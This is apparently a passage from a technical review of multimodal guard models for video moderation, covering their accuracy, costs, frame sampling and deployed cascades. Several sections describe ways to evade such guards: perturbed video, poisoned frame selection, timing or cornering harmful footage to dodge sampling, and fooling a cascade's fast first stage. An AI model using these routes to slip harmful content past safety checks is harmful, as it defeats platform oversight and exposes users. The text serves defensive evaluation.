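Moderators can also send a model several frames together, which is how people saw them in Cao, Guo and colleagues' test. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) compared this method with uploading the video file itself, which they call native video. They used 300 TikTok videos from accounts in France, Italy and Sweden. Two native speakers per country labelled each video as harmful or harmless and settled their disagreements together.

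The measure was Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with eight evenly spaced frames:

| Input to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Agreement with the human labels (κ) |
|---|---|
| Caption and transcript | 0.17 |
| Video file, without caption | 0.38 |
| Eight frames, caption and transcript | 0.42 |

Each call with eight frames cost about half as much as one with the video file. Only the model that received frames also received the caption and a written transcript, so the result does not show that still frames are better than video. The difference in agreement was also small, and on the Italian videos agreement was higher with the video file, at 0.51 compared with 0.46.

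The task was hard for people too. Agreement between the two annotators was κ = 0.54 before they discussed their differences. The eight-frame version of Gemini missed 48 of 100 harmful videos (48%) and wrongly flagged 24 of 190 harmless ones (about 13%). On a platform where most uploads are harmless, that false-alarm rate would be far too high for automatic blocking.

Saffari and Pierri then ran both versions on a larger sample. Of the 5,108 videos that received two verdicts, Gemini flagged 33.6% when given the video file and 29.7% when given the frames and text. It flagged more videos for sexual and graphic material with the file, and more for harassment, which often depends on words, with the frames and text. Nobody had labelled this sample by hand, so it is unclear which version was more accurate.

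Google's safety system also refused to process about 1.1% of the videos. Among the refusals that Saffari and Pierri could link to a search term, the rate was highest for nudity, at about 4.8%. A platform that treated a refusal as a pass would therefore let through some of the most explicit videos, so platforms should block refused videos or send them to a human reviewer.

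## Guard models that judge the whole clip

Saffari and Pierri turned Gemini, a general-purpose model, into a moderator by giving it instructions. Developers train clip guards specifically for moderation. Besides the frames, a clip guard usually takes a written policy, which sets out what the operator allows and forbids. Some clip guards also process the soundtrack or accompanying text. The output is a list of the rules that the video breaks, often with an explanation. Chen, Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEWATCH*, write the task as:

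({c₁, …, cₙ}, T) = G({π₁, …, πₙ}, q, S(v))

Here v is the video, S picks the frames, q is the instruction to the guard G, and π₁ to πₙ are the rules. Each flag cᵢ is 1 if the video breaks rule i and 0 otherwise, and T is the explanation.

Unlike a frame filter, a clip guard can take the order of the frames into account. It also has its own weights and never answers the user, whereas Kang and colleagues' filter relied on the protected model. An operator can therefore rewrite the policy or replace the guard without retraining the protected model, and can put a guard in front of a closed model. However, every video has to pass through two models.

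### SafeWatch from frames to verdict

Chen and colleagues built SafeWatch on InternVL2-8B, an open video-language model with 8 billion parameters. Its safety policy covers sexual content, harassment, violence, misinformation, illegal activity and extremism.

SafeWatch first splits the video into events. Existing software can find cuts, but one event may span several shots. Chen and colleagues therefore had people correct the software's output on 742 videos, mostly by merging segments, and trained a small network on most of these videos. On the remaining 74, the network had an F1 of 94.6%, compared with 87.8% for the best cut detector.

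SafeWatch then takes one frame from each event. The test videos average about a minute in length and 7.4 events, so the model typically receives seven or eight frames, or about 1,900 visual tokens. This helps with short harmful scenes. A violent clip between two cuts should form its own event and get its own frame, whereas evenly spaced sampling might skip it. But the model cannot follow movement within an event. If a shove and a fall happen in one continuous shot, it may receive only a picture of someone on the ground.

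The next step changes how the model reads the policy. A language model normally reads the rules one after another, and a rule's position can affect how much attention it gets, which is the weight the model gives to its tokens while processing other tokens. In InternVL2-8B, the correlation between a rule's position and its attention was −0.90, so earlier rules got more. SafeWatch processes the rules in parallel. Each rule can draw on the video and the instruction but not on the other rules, and all the rules get the same position code. This weakened the correlation with position to −0.09, while the correlation between attention and the category of harm in the video rose from 0.01 to 0.73.

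The order of the rules should therefore hardly matter, but their wording still does. When Chen and colleagues shuffled and rephrased the rules, SafeWatch's accuracy fell from about 72% to 64.7%. GPT-4o's fell by only about one percentage point, though from a much lower level. SafeWatch scored 64.5% when one subcategory of each rule became permissible. An operator who writes a new policy should probably expect results closer to these than to the headline figure.

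SafeWatch also drops visual tokens that have little to do with a rule. It scores token j for rule i as follows:

r(i, j) = (Qᵢ · Kⱼ) / Σₖ (Qₖ · Kⱼ)

Qᵢ is the model's internal representation of the rule and Kⱼ is that of the token. The sum runs over all the rules, so a token scores highly if it matters more to this rule than to the others. For each rule, the guard keeps only the highest-scoring tokens. Accuracy was 69.9% without this step and 72.6% with it, perhaps because irrelevant tokens had interfered with the guard's judgments. Accuracy was still 65.3% when the guard dropped 95% of the tokens, but fell to 55.9% when it dropped 99%. The time per video fell only slightly, from 4.2 to 3.9 seconds.

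Finally, the model writes a description of the video, then the flags, then the explanation.

### How Chen and colleagues trained and tested it

SafeWatch-Bench, the accompanying dataset, has over 2 million videos. To label a video, one AI model proposed a verdict for each event, others argued for or against it, and a stronger model such as GPT-4o decided whether they agreed. Human reviewers then checked only about a tenth of the dataset, by inspecting samples from 3,247 batches of 64 videos. They sent back 448 batches for new labels and eventually discarded 106, which left 199,604 videos for training and 1,420 for testing.

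Training had three stages:

| Stage | Training material | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | None | 29.1% |
| 1. Moderation mixed with general video tasks | 80,000 moderation videos and 30,000 ordinary ones | 63.9% |
| 2. Moderation only, with token dropping switched on | 199,000 moderation videos | 67.3% |
| 3. Learning to prefer better answers | 60,000 pairs of answers | 72.6% |

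The ordinary videos in the first stage keep the model from losing its general understanding of video. The second stage gets the model used to reduced input, because it tended to repeat itself without this stage. Each pair in the third stage contrasts a good explanation with one that is vague, too long or wrong, partly to reduce false alarms.

Most of the improvement came from the data. Training on the same dataset without SafeWatch's special components raised accuracy from 29.1% to 62.0%. Leaving the written policy out of that training lowered accuracy to 52.3%.

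SafeWatch was 72.6% accurate on the 830 real test videos, 29.2 points above GPT-4o, the next best model. This gap overstates how far SafeWatch would lead on another platform's videos, because its training and test labels came from the same process. The comparison is also dated, since GPT-4o is from 2024.

Chen and colleagues ran a further test on five older datasets. They report accuracy, precision and recall, from which one can calculate the false-alarm rate:

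| Dataset | Subject | Accuracy | Recall | Implied false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XD-Violence | Violence | 93.8% | 92.9% | 3% |
| UCF-Crime | Crime on surveillance cameras | 96.4% | 96.8% | 7% |
| FakeSV | Fake news in short videos | 71.9% | 67.9% | 22% |
| LSPD | Pornography | 93.8% | 98.8% | 36% |
| FVC | Misleading user videos | 79.8% | 93.5% | 68% |

Most of the test videos were harmful, so a model could have high accuracy despite many false alarms. On LSPD, flagging every video would have been about 85% accurate. The false-alarm rates are rough, since the FVC test, judging by the percentages, seems to have had only about 22 harmless videos. The tests were also not fully independent, because Chen and colleagues list LSPD, XD-Violence and FVC among the sources of their own dataset.

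### GuardReasoner-Omni

SafeWatch explains its verdict after giving it. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained guards to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The guards come in two sizes, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and accept text, images, video and audio. They judge the user's request and, if there is one, the guarded model's response.

The 181,000 training samples came from existing safety datasets in the four media. A much larger model received each sample with its correct label and wrote reasoning that led to that label. Three rounds of automated review then corrected weak reasoning. In the first stage of training, the guards learned to reproduce this reasoning and the verdict.

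The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and becomes more likely to give those that earn a high reward. Zhu and colleagues used only samples that the guard sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. The reward was:

R = F × (A − C)

F is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 otherwise. A gives half a point for a correct verdict on the request and half for a correct verdict on the response. C is a penalty for length:

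C = β · tanh(max(0, L − L₀) / L₀)

L is the length of the answer, L₀ the target length and β the largest possible penalty. The penalty applies only when both verdicts are right, so training does not reward the guard for shortening its reasoning on cases it gets wrong.

This stage cut the average answer from about 280 tokens to 177 but raised average F1 on requests by only about one point. Reinforcement learning without the length penalty produced almost the same F1 but did not shorten the answers.

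The table gives F1 scores on video. GuardReasoner-VL is an image guard that judged 16 frames separately and flagged the video if it flagged any frame. HolmesVAU is a model specialized for unusual events that does not accept text with the video.

| Test | GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | GuardReasoner-Omni 7B | HolmesVAU 2B | GuardReasoner-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | 89.6% | 89.9% | 82.5% | 76.1% |
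| XD-Violence | 95.1% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 86.3% |
| FVC | 70.9% | 69.1% | 63.5% | 62.7% |
| SafeSora (text and video) | 57.7% | 57.9% | – | 43.2% |
| VA-SafetyBench (text and video) | 84.5% | 91.4% | – | 79.5% |

GuardReasoner-Omni, a 7B guard that judges the whole clip, beat the frame-by-frame guard by 6 to 15 points. Part of the gap may come from its training data, which included samples from UCF-Crime, XD-Violence and SafeSora, datasets that also supplied test videos. Even so, its F1 on SafeSora stayed below 60%.

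A guard that accepts both sound and pictures may not have learned to connect them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their data mostly contain one medium, or text with one other medium. Such data prepare a guard poorly for videos like those Wang and colleagues made, in which the narration makes a harmless picture harmful.

*OmniGuard* (2025) had already introduced two guards for the same four media, also with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters and trained on reasoning from other models. The 7B version outperformed both specialised guards and general models in the paper's own tests.

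### What written reasoning adds

Neither main guard's paper includes a clean test of whether reasoning improves verdicts. Zhu and colleagues did not train a version of GuardReasoner-Omni without reasoning. When Chen and colleagues asked models for only labels, accuracy rose to 91.4% for SafeWatch and 82.2% for GPT-4o. But both models' F1 fell, so the accuracy and F1 tests probably count correct answers differently.

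The best evidence comes from *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which trained four versions of a 3B guard called PerceptGuard. The first learned only from safety labels. The second also learned how the risk of a whole request relates to the risk of its parts. For example, its score should rise when harmless parts combine into something harmful. The third also learned to write reasons, and the fourth to name the type of attack. At test time, all four gave a verdict without writing anything.

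The first five rows below give F1. The last gives recall on Jiang and colleagues' own benchmark of harmful requests to video generators:

| Test | Labels only | With risk relations | With reasons | With attack types | GuardReasoner-Omni 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-Crime | 83.3% | 89.1% | 89.9% | 91.4% | 89.6% |
| XD-Violence | 93.2% | 95.5% | 95.0% | 96.3% | 95.1% |
| FVC | 69.5% | 71.0% | 71.8% | 71.2% | 70.9% |
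| SafeSora | 60.3% | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.1% | 57.7% |
| VA-SafetyBench | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 84.5% |
| Multi2AV-Safety | 71.4% | 76.2% | 82.2% | 86.1% | 71.5% |

Training a guard to write reasons changed F1 by less than one point on every video test. It raised recall on the generator benchmark by six points, perhaps because those requests more often require a guard to connect several parts. Some of that increase may come from the guard flagging more readily. On a separate set of 14,000 responses to image questions, the same training cut missed harm from 719 cases to 425 but raised false alarms from 4,404 to 5,279.

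A guard model may gain little accuracy from writing out its reasons at run time. GuardReasoner-Omni writes them out, and PerceptGuard matched or beat it on all six tests without doing so. The comparison isn't strict, because Jiang and colleagues used about half of GuardReasoner-Omni's training set and added their own labels. Written reasons are still useful because a human moderator can check them against the video.

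### Checking what a generator makes

A platform that hosts uploads receives a finished video, and the uploader controls every pixel. The operator of a video generator can first check the request, including any images, sound or video that the user supplies, and then check the result before releasing it. The user affects the result only through the generator, so a perturbation computed to fool the guard should be harder to get into the result than into an upload.

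Checking the request saves the compute needed to generate a video, but a harmful request does not always produce a harmful video. Jiang and colleagues sent 11,024 harmful requests to Seedance 2.0, a commercial generator with its own safeguards. It returned no video for 3,804 of them. Experts judged 3,750 (52%) of the 7,220 videos it did return to be harmful.

Each request in the benchmark combines at least two of text, image, audio and video. In 1,450 requests every part is harmless by itself, in 7,224 only some parts are harmful, and in 2,350 all of them are. Some requests state their aim openly. Others disguise it, use text or speech computed to get past safeguards, or split a harmful event into harmless fragments in order. Jiang and colleagues ran eight existing guards and PerceptGuard on the requests. Recall for four of them was:

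| Guard | All requests | Open | Disguised | Computed text or speech | Ordered fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeWatch | 9.7% | 13.5% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni (general model) | 61.4% | 73.8% | 39.3% | 52.3% | 48.8% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni 3B | 71.5% | 85.9% | 51.0% | 49.9% | 52.1% |
| PerceptGuard | 86.1% | 85.4% | 83.1% | 94.9% | 91.7% |

GuardReasoner-Omni caught most open requests but only about half of the rest. PerceptGuard's lead warrants more caution because the same researchers built the guard and the benchmark. They also trained the guard on reproductions of five of the benchmark's attack methods, although they kept individual scenarios and exact templates separate.

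SafeWatch's overall figure understates how well it detects harmful video, because about half of the requests contained no video and the benchmark counted these as missed. SafeWatch flagged 1,072 (19.5%) of the 5,500 requests that included video. In some of those 5,500 requests, the harm was in sound or still images, which SafeWatch cannot process.

SafeWatch's results on ordinary video datasets are harder to explain. Jiang and colleagues measured an F1 of 60.5% on UCF-Crime, 63.0% on XD-Violence and 61.6% on FVC. Chen and colleagues had reported 97.9%, 95.8% and 87.8%. The two groups used different selections of videos, and differences in the policy text or model version may also have contributed. Zhu and colleagues describe SafeWatch as closed-source and relied on its published accuracy, so their comparison does not help explain the difference.

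Harmless material around a harmful part also weakens detection. GuardReasoner-Omni caught 88% of open four-part requests when all four parts were harmful, but 56% when only one was. Jiang and colleagues then kept 100 harmful parts fixed and added harmless ones. Going from one harmless part to three cut recall from 73% to 56% for GuardReasoner-Omni and from 79% to 60% for Qwen3-Omni.

False alarms were common too. Of 550 harmless requests, GuardReasoner-Omni flagged 24.0%, Qwen3-Omni 10.2% and PerceptGuard 8.5%. Jiang and colleagues made these requests by removing the harmful parts of harmful ones, so they are probably harder to judge than most users' requests.

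They had three general models, rather than the guards, judge 32,592 finished videos from four generators. All three models agreed on only 62% of the videos, and a majority called 49% harmful. Three human experts all agreed on 96%, and a majority called 76% harmful. The models therefore missed at least about 35% of the videos that the experts considered harmful. Many of the errors that reviewers noticed involved writing and symbols inside the frames, or harm that sound and picture conveyed together.

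SafeWatch is one of the few clip guards with results on finished generated videos. It averaged 72.0% accuracy on 590 such videos, almost the same as on real footage, but its accuracy on videos of abuse was 53.3%, down from 71.3% on real footage. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to generators that could not yet depict such complex behaviour clearly. They had already discarded 57.3% of their generated videos for failing to match the request. Current generators are much better, so the test needs repeating.

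### Attacks aimed at the guard

An attacker may want a guard to pass something harmful or to block something harmless. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies the second kind of attack on guards that process text and images. An attacker could get harmless videos blocked to silence other users or to make an operator lose trust in the guard.

There appears to be no published test of SafeWatch, GuardReasoner-Omni or OmniGuard against perturbed video or video designed to pass them. The computed attacks in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark target generators rather than guard models, and use only text and speech. Jiang and colleagues also tried perturbed images but left them out because the effect did not transfer reliably between video generators, and they found no reliable method for video.

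Attacks on general video-language models are indirect evidence that guards are vulnerable, since developers build guards from such models. In *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025), perturbations of up to 16/255 made most models significantly worse at classifying videos. GPT-4o lost 5.2 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 6.5, while Claude 4 Sonnet scored 1.6 points higher on the perturbed videos. These attacks were designed to cause any wrong answer. Making a guard report that a violent video is safe requires a specific wrong answer, which may be harder.

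An attacker may be able to exploit the parts of SafeWatch that make it efficient. *Poisoning Prompt-Guided Sampling in Video Large Language Models* studies an attack on moderators that choose frames by their relevance to the prompt. The attacker can neither query the target nor know which selection method it uses. SafeWatch selects visual tokens by their relevance to a rule, so a perturbation that lowered the scores of harmful tokens could remove them before the model judges the clip, though nobody appears to have tested this.

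Other attacks need no perturbation. Zhu, Song and colleagues assume an attacker who knows how many frames a moderator samples and uses that to decide where to place harmful footage. SafeWatch chooses frames by event, which should make a short inserted clip harder to hide. This would not help with harmful footage that stays in one corner of the picture throughout, because every sampled frame already contains it and the model still has to detect it.

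A direct test of a clip guard needs an attacker who knows the defence, as does a test of a consistency detector. The attack succeeds if people judge the video harmful but the guard passes it. The attacker should optimise against the whole system, including event splitting and token dropping, because a perturbation computed on fixed frames might fail if the guard chooses different ones. Zhu, Liu and colleagues have released the GuardReasoner-Omni models, so independent researchers could run this test now, but attackers could also practise on the same weights.

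## What it costs to scan a long video

A guard model can check only the frames it receives, and each extra frame adds processing time and tokens. An operator can feasibly send nearly every frame of a ten-second clip, but for a one-hour video must either skip most of the footage or use far more computation.

### The chance of sampling a harmful scene

Coverage is the chance that at least one sampled frame falls inside a harmful segment. Suppose a sampler takes N evenly spaced frames from a video of length T, starting at a random point. The gap between frames is T/N, and a segment of length s has this coverage:

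coverage = min(1, s · N/T)

With 32 frames from a one-hour video, the gap is 112.5 seconds, so a 10-second harmful segment has a coverage of about 9%. A frame every 10 seconds always catches the segment, but that takes 360 frames. At InternVL3.5's 256 visual tokens per frame, the costs are:

| Frames from one hour | Gap between frames | Coverage of a 10-second segment | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
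| 32 | 112.5 s | 9% | 8,192 |
| 128 | 28.1 s | 36% | 32,768 |
| 256 | 14.1 s | 71% | 65,536 |
| 360 | 10 s | 100% | 92,160 |
| 3,600 | 1 s | 100% | 921,600 |

*Beyond Frame Selection* (2026) gives 210 tokens per frame for LLaVA-Video, which would bring the 360 frames down to 75,600 tokens. It also reports that a long-video method using about 32,000 tokens took 9 seconds and 25 gigabytes of graphics memory to answer one question. One frame per second from a one-hour video would take about 29 times as many tokens.

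The formula assumes a random starting point, but samplers often use a fixed one. The sampler in *VideoOdyssey* (2026), a benchmark of very long videos, always picks the same frames from a given video. The videos average 109 minutes, so even 256 frames are about 26 seconds apart on average. Anyone who knows the sampling rule can work out which footage the model will skip, and any segment shorter than the gap can have a coverage of zero. A random start makes the skipped footage harder to predict but does not raise the average coverage.

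Scanning again from a new random starting point helps, but less than putting the same total number of frames into one evenly spaced scan. Eleven independent scans of 32 frames would catch the 10-second segment 64% of the time, while a single evenly spaced scan of 352 frames would catch it 98% of the time.

A single sampled frame may also have little influence among many harmless ones. In their study of harmful footage that models fail to report, Cao and colleagues simulated how many sampled frames would fall inside an inserted segment. With 32 frames, a segment filling 8% of the video, or almost five minutes of an hour, had only slightly more than an even chance of appearing in three of them.

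### Covering more footage for the same money

Shrinking frames lets a model process more of them with the same number of tokens. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) compares three ways to use about 5,760 tokens: 16 frames at full resolution, 64 at half the width and height, or 256 at a quarter. Many small frames generally worked better than a few large ones, except on tasks that depend on fine detail. In a one-hour video, going from 16 evenly spaced frames to 256 would raise the chance of sampling a given 10-second segment from 4% to 71%.

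However, shrinking frames makes small pictures inside them harder to recognise. An inset a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the frame covers 4% of its area, or about 14 tokens at full resolution. Shrinking the frame to a quarter of its width and height reduces that to less than one token.

More frames do not always produce better answers. In *VideoOdyssey*, doubling the frames from 64 to 128 changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 51.1% to 50.4%. Using more frames raised Qwen3-VL-235B's accuracy from 38.1% to 40.6% but lowered Qwen3-Omni-30B's from 31.2% to 28.7%. These were general questions about long videos. Extra frames may help more when a moderator is looking for one brief scene, since a smaller sample may miss it entirely.

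Another option is to choose frames by content. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding*, describe InfoShot, a sampler that ByteDance uses in TikTok's moderation system. A small image network turns frames into vectors, and InfoShot splits the video where the vectors before and after a point differ most. It then takes two frames from each shot. One is typical of the shot, and the other has the highest score for being unusual:

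u = ½(1 − g) + ½v

Here g is the frame's average similarity to the rest of the shot, and v is how much it differs from its neighboring frames, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. SafeWatch, by comparison, keeps only one frame per event.

Zhao and colleagues tested InfoShot and three other samplers on 8,000 short videos, each with an unrelated picture inserted for less than a second. Each sampler could take one frame every two seconds. At that rate, evenly spaced frames would catch a half-second picture 25% of the time. InfoShot caught the inserted pictures more often on average than the other samplers, though not for every type of insertion. It keeps only one unusual frame per shot, so a harmless flash could displace a harmful one. Even with InfoShot, a one-hour video sampled at the same rate would produce 1,800 frames, or about 461,000 tokens.

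Choosing frames takes time too, because the sampler has to examine many more than it keeps. In *Wavelet-based Frame Selection by Detecting Semantic Boundary for Long Video Understanding* (2026), scoring the candidate frames took 19.4 seconds, most of the preparation time. Considering fewer candidates from longer videos cut this to 5.8 seconds. At the lowest rate, one candidate every four seconds, a one-second shot has a 25% chance of being considered.

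Even extracting the candidate frames from the file takes a lot of processing. Compressed video stores most frames as changes to other frames, so the software must often decode several frames to obtain one. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* found that decoding a dense set of candidates took far more processing than decoding a few evenly spaced frames.

Checks for tampering are harder to run on only a sample of frames, because they need neighbouring frames. One hour of video at 30 frames per second contains 108,000 frames. If the 0.03 to 0.4 seconds reported for AdvIT is the time per frame, checking them all would take between 54 minutes and 12 hours.

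### Sampled but not recognised

Coverage sets an upper limit on detection, because a model may receive a harmful frame and still fail to recognise it. Besides the corner clips mentioned earlier, Cao and colleagues tested two other ways of adding harmful footage to 200 ordinary videos. They replaced four seconds of the video with a harmful clip, or blended the clip into every frame at 50% opacity. For each placement, they asked the five models directly whether the video contained violence, crime or pornography, and counted "no" as an omission. The average omission rates were:

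| Placement | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-second replacement | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Corner of every frame | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Blended into every frame | 93% | 82% | 93% |

Cao and colleagues identify three causes: sparse sampling, the merging of visual tokens, and weak use of visual evidence when the model writes its answer. Sparse sampling can affect only the four-second replacements, since the other two placements put harmful material in every frame. Even for those replacements, it probably doesn't fully explain the misses. If a model takes 16 frames from a two-minute video, about half of all four-second clips should contain a sampled frame, yet the models missed at least 91% in each category.

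Merging tokens mainly hurts small details. A common method reduces a grid of 14 by 14 tokens to 7 by 7, which leaves about two tokens for a corner clip covering 4% of the picture. In another test by Cao and colleagues, LLaVA-Video-7B's omission rate fell below 20% only when the clip filled half the frame's width and height.

The blended clips covered the whole picture, so losing small details is unlikely to explain why they were missed. To look for another cause, Cao and colleagues compared LLaVA-Video-7B with its own visual encoder. Harmful videos could be identified from the encoder's output much more often than the full model identified them. The encoder's output therefore contained the necessary information, but the model did not use it in its answer. The two did about equally well on harmless videos, as expected, because a model that almost always answers "no" will be right about those.

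Cao and colleagues list nine cases in which the model correctly answered "yes", and in all nine it gave the wrong time range for the harm. For a video lasting 2 minutes 39 seconds, it placed the harmful scene at almost 1 hour 43 minutes. A human reviewer would have to search the whole video to find the scene.

Cao and colleagues also tried denser sampling, choosing frames by their relevance to the question, and having another model check for harm. The omission rate still ranged from 71% to 95%. The study tested five models from 2024 with at most 32 billion parameters, so current models may do considerably better. It did not include closed models or models built for long videos.

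### SafeLens: a quick verdict or a slow one

Running the same slow analysis on every video wastes time on the easy ones. *SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that judges clear cases quickly and analyses only the rest in detail.

SafeLens takes 2 to 20 frames from a video, at most one per second. Qwen3-VL-2B, a small video-language model, processes the frames and the safety policy once, without generating any text. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, then gives a probability for each of six kinds of harm and for "safe". If the highest probability is at least 0.9, SafeLens accepts that verdict. Otherwise, a captioning model describes each frame, and Qwen3-VL-2B processes the frames again with the captions and probabilities, writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

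The average time depends on q, the share of videos that need the slow path:

average time = t_fast + q · t_slow

On a B200, a data-centre graphics processor, the fast path took 0.04 seconds and the slow path took 5.02 seconds, including 4.45 seconds to write the reasoning. The test videos averaged 1.76 seconds, which implies that about 34% of them took the slow path. The share was 33% on the validation videos, which Nahin and colleagues used to choose the threshold.

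The test set contains 535 AI-generated videos from SafeWatch-Bench. The table shows how often each guard chose the right category:

| Category | SafeLens | SafeWatch-8B | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 92.3% | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Abuse | 62.3% | 30.4% | 28.3% |
| Violence | 65.7% | 71.1% | 84.1% |
| Misinformation | 76.4% | 50.2% | 16.4% |
| Illegal activity | 70.5% | 23.1% | 52.6% |
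| Extreme content | 89.8% | 62.9% | 47.6% |
| Safe | 79.5% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Average | 76.7% | 59.5% | 59.1% |

SafeLens has the highest average, but it wrongly flagged 20.5% of safe videos, compared with 9.2% for each of the others. The average gives all seven categories equal weight, whereas most uploads to a real platform are safe. A harmful video flagged under the wrong category also counts as an error, even though a platform would block it. The results therefore do not show that SafeLens would make fewer mistakes about what to block.

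It did better on 1,004 real videos that Nahin and colleagues had kept out of training and threshold selection, averaging 83.7% compared with 54.5% for GPT-5.4 and 53.4% for SafeWatch. However, it wrongly flagged 9.5% of safe videos, compared with 4.2% for SafeWatch.

On the generated videos, the probe alone averaged 73.1% and wrongly flagged 12.4% of safe videos. Adding the slow path raised the average by 3.6 points, mostly by improving results on misinformation and abuse, but it also raised the false-alarm rate by 8 points and made the guard 44 times slower. An operator who mainly wants to avoid blocking harmless uploads might do better with the probe alone.

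Evidence from still images also suggests that a guard can often do without written reasoning. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, compared a guard that gives its verdict in a single pass with one that reasons first, but did not test them on video. When judging another model's responses, the single-pass guard had an F1 of 77.3%, compared with 76.6% for the reasoning guard, and was about 150 times faster. The reasoning guard did better at judging users' requests, mainly when the request was an image alone.

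SafeLens's scanning times cannot simply be applied to long videos. The generated test clips averaged six seconds, so a few frames covered them well. With its maximum of 20 frames, SafeLens would sample a one-hour video once every three minutes, and a 10-second segment would have less than a 6% chance of containing a sampled frame.

An operator could instead split the hour into 180 windows of 20 seconds and take one frame per second from each. At 1.76 seconds per window, checking them all would take over five minutes, and probably longer because each window has about three times as many frames as a test clip. At the 9.5% false-alarm rate measured on real videos, about 17 windows of a harmless film would be flagged. Checking each window separately would also miss any harm that emerges only from scenes far apart.

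### Problems with SafeWatch's labels

Nahin and colleagues trained SafeLens on SafeWatch-Bench but criticise its labels, most of which no person has checked. In a random sample they found several errors, including a video marked as safe that made unverified medical claims and a video marked as sexual that had no sexual content. They do not estimate how common such errors are.

To remove harmful training examples, they measured how training on each one would affect the model's errors on the validation videos:

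I(i, j) = ∇ℓᵢ · ∇ℓⱼ

The two gradients are the directions in which changing the model's weights would increase its error on training video i and validation video j. If they point the same way, learning from i should also help with j. Nahin and colleagues kept a training video only if it helped on average with validation videos of the same category and did no harm on average across all categories. They started with the public 6% of SafeWatch's 2 million videos. The filter removed about 60% of those, leaving 48,337, or about 2.4% of the full dataset.

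Filtering raised SafeLens's average accuracy from 73.9% to 76.7%. Training on an equally large random selection gave 73.0%, so the gain came from which videos were kept. Nahin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the removed videos probably had correct labels. Two people who checked 100 videos that passed the filter agreed closely with the existing labels, but without the same check on unfiltered videos, it is unclear how much the labels improved. The validation and test labels also come from SafeWatch-Bench, so any systematic errors in them could affect both the filter and the final scores.

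### Cascades on real platforms

In a cascade, a model that uses little compute selects which videos go to a model that uses more. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade that TikTok has deployed. Its first stage, the router, compares each upload with a bank of known high-risk videos and passes on those that are similar enough. The second stage is a video-language model with 7 billion parameters. It answers "yes" or "no" with a single token, and the system converts the model's scores for the two answers into a probability.

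The router removed 97.5% of videos before they reached the large model. Wang and colleagues report that the cascade costs 1.5% as much as running the large model on every upload. That seems slightly too low, since the remaining 2.5% of videos should cost about 2.5% as much, plus the cost of the router, but the saving is very large either way. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the system acted on 41% more videos, and adding the large model improved precision by 19%.

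The figures do not measure how many harmful videos the router missed. For the main offline test, Wang and colleagues drew 50,000 videos from those the router had sent to the large model, so the sample excludes any it missed. They acknowledge that the router may cause missed detections. If the router sends 80% of harmful videos to the large model, which catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 72%, and even a perfect large model could not raise this above 80%.

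Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure such a loss in *UNIVID*. UNIVID is a newer ByteDance system in which a 7-billion-parameter model captions every video. A filter uses the captions and other signals to decide which videos need further checks. In a simulated test, with the threshold set so that 65% of flagged videos were real violations, the filter caught 78.2% of violations, compared with 72.3% without UNIVID. Even with UNIVID, more than a fifth of violations would never reach the later stages.

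Yang and colleagues estimate that captioning a million videos costs $180 with UNIVID, $3,444 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and $4,830 with GPT-4.1. On ByteDance's own test, UNIVID's captions included 54.3% of the details that made videos violations, compared with 55.1% for Gemini and 36.1% for GPT-4.1. A specialised model may therefore be cheap enough to run on every short video, which would reduce the need for a cruder first filter.

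Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, judges videos with KuaiMod, a 7-billion-parameter model described in *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A cluster of 48 consumer graphics cards processes 6.81 videos per second, or about 588,000 per day, which is close to the average of 600,000 that the system has to judge. Each video takes roughly seven seconds of one card's time.

In a live experiment, KuaiMod checked only videos that users had reported more than five times, so user reports served as the first stage. The rate of user reports fell by 24% on one of Kuaishou's services and 19% on another. Lu and colleagues do not say how much computation they saved by checking only these videos. The drawback is that users must report a harmful video at least six times before the model checks it, so this method would be a poor safeguard for material that a platform must block before anyone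 sees it.

### When the fast stage is confidently wrong

If the first stage of a cascade clears a harmful video, the video never reaches the second stage. An attacker therefore needs to fool only the first model, which uses less compute. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) examines how cascades of language models fail under attack, but there appears to be no published test of SafeLens, *Filter-And-Refine* or KuaiMod against an attacker who targets the first stage.

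SafeLens makes confident errors even without an attacker. Nahin and colleagues report how many validation videos the probe settled at each threshold and how often it was right. Multiplying the share settled by the error rate gives the last column:

| Threshold | Settled by the probe | Correct among those | Settled wrongly, out of all videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.9% | 85.7% | 13.9% |
| 0.6 | 92.6% | 87.1% | 11.9% |
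| 0.7 | 86.0% | 88.8% | 9.6% |
| 0.8 | 79.5% | 91.2% | 7.0% |
| 0.9 | 67.4% | 94.9% | 3.4% |

The last column includes false alarms and harmful videos placed in the wrong category, so the share of harmful videos wrongly cleared is smaller than the figures there. Nahin and colleagues call 0.9 a conservative and safe choice. That may be reasonable for ordinary uploads, but an attacker would look for videos that the probe clears with high confidence. The figures in the table are weak evidence of how often such an attempt would succeed.

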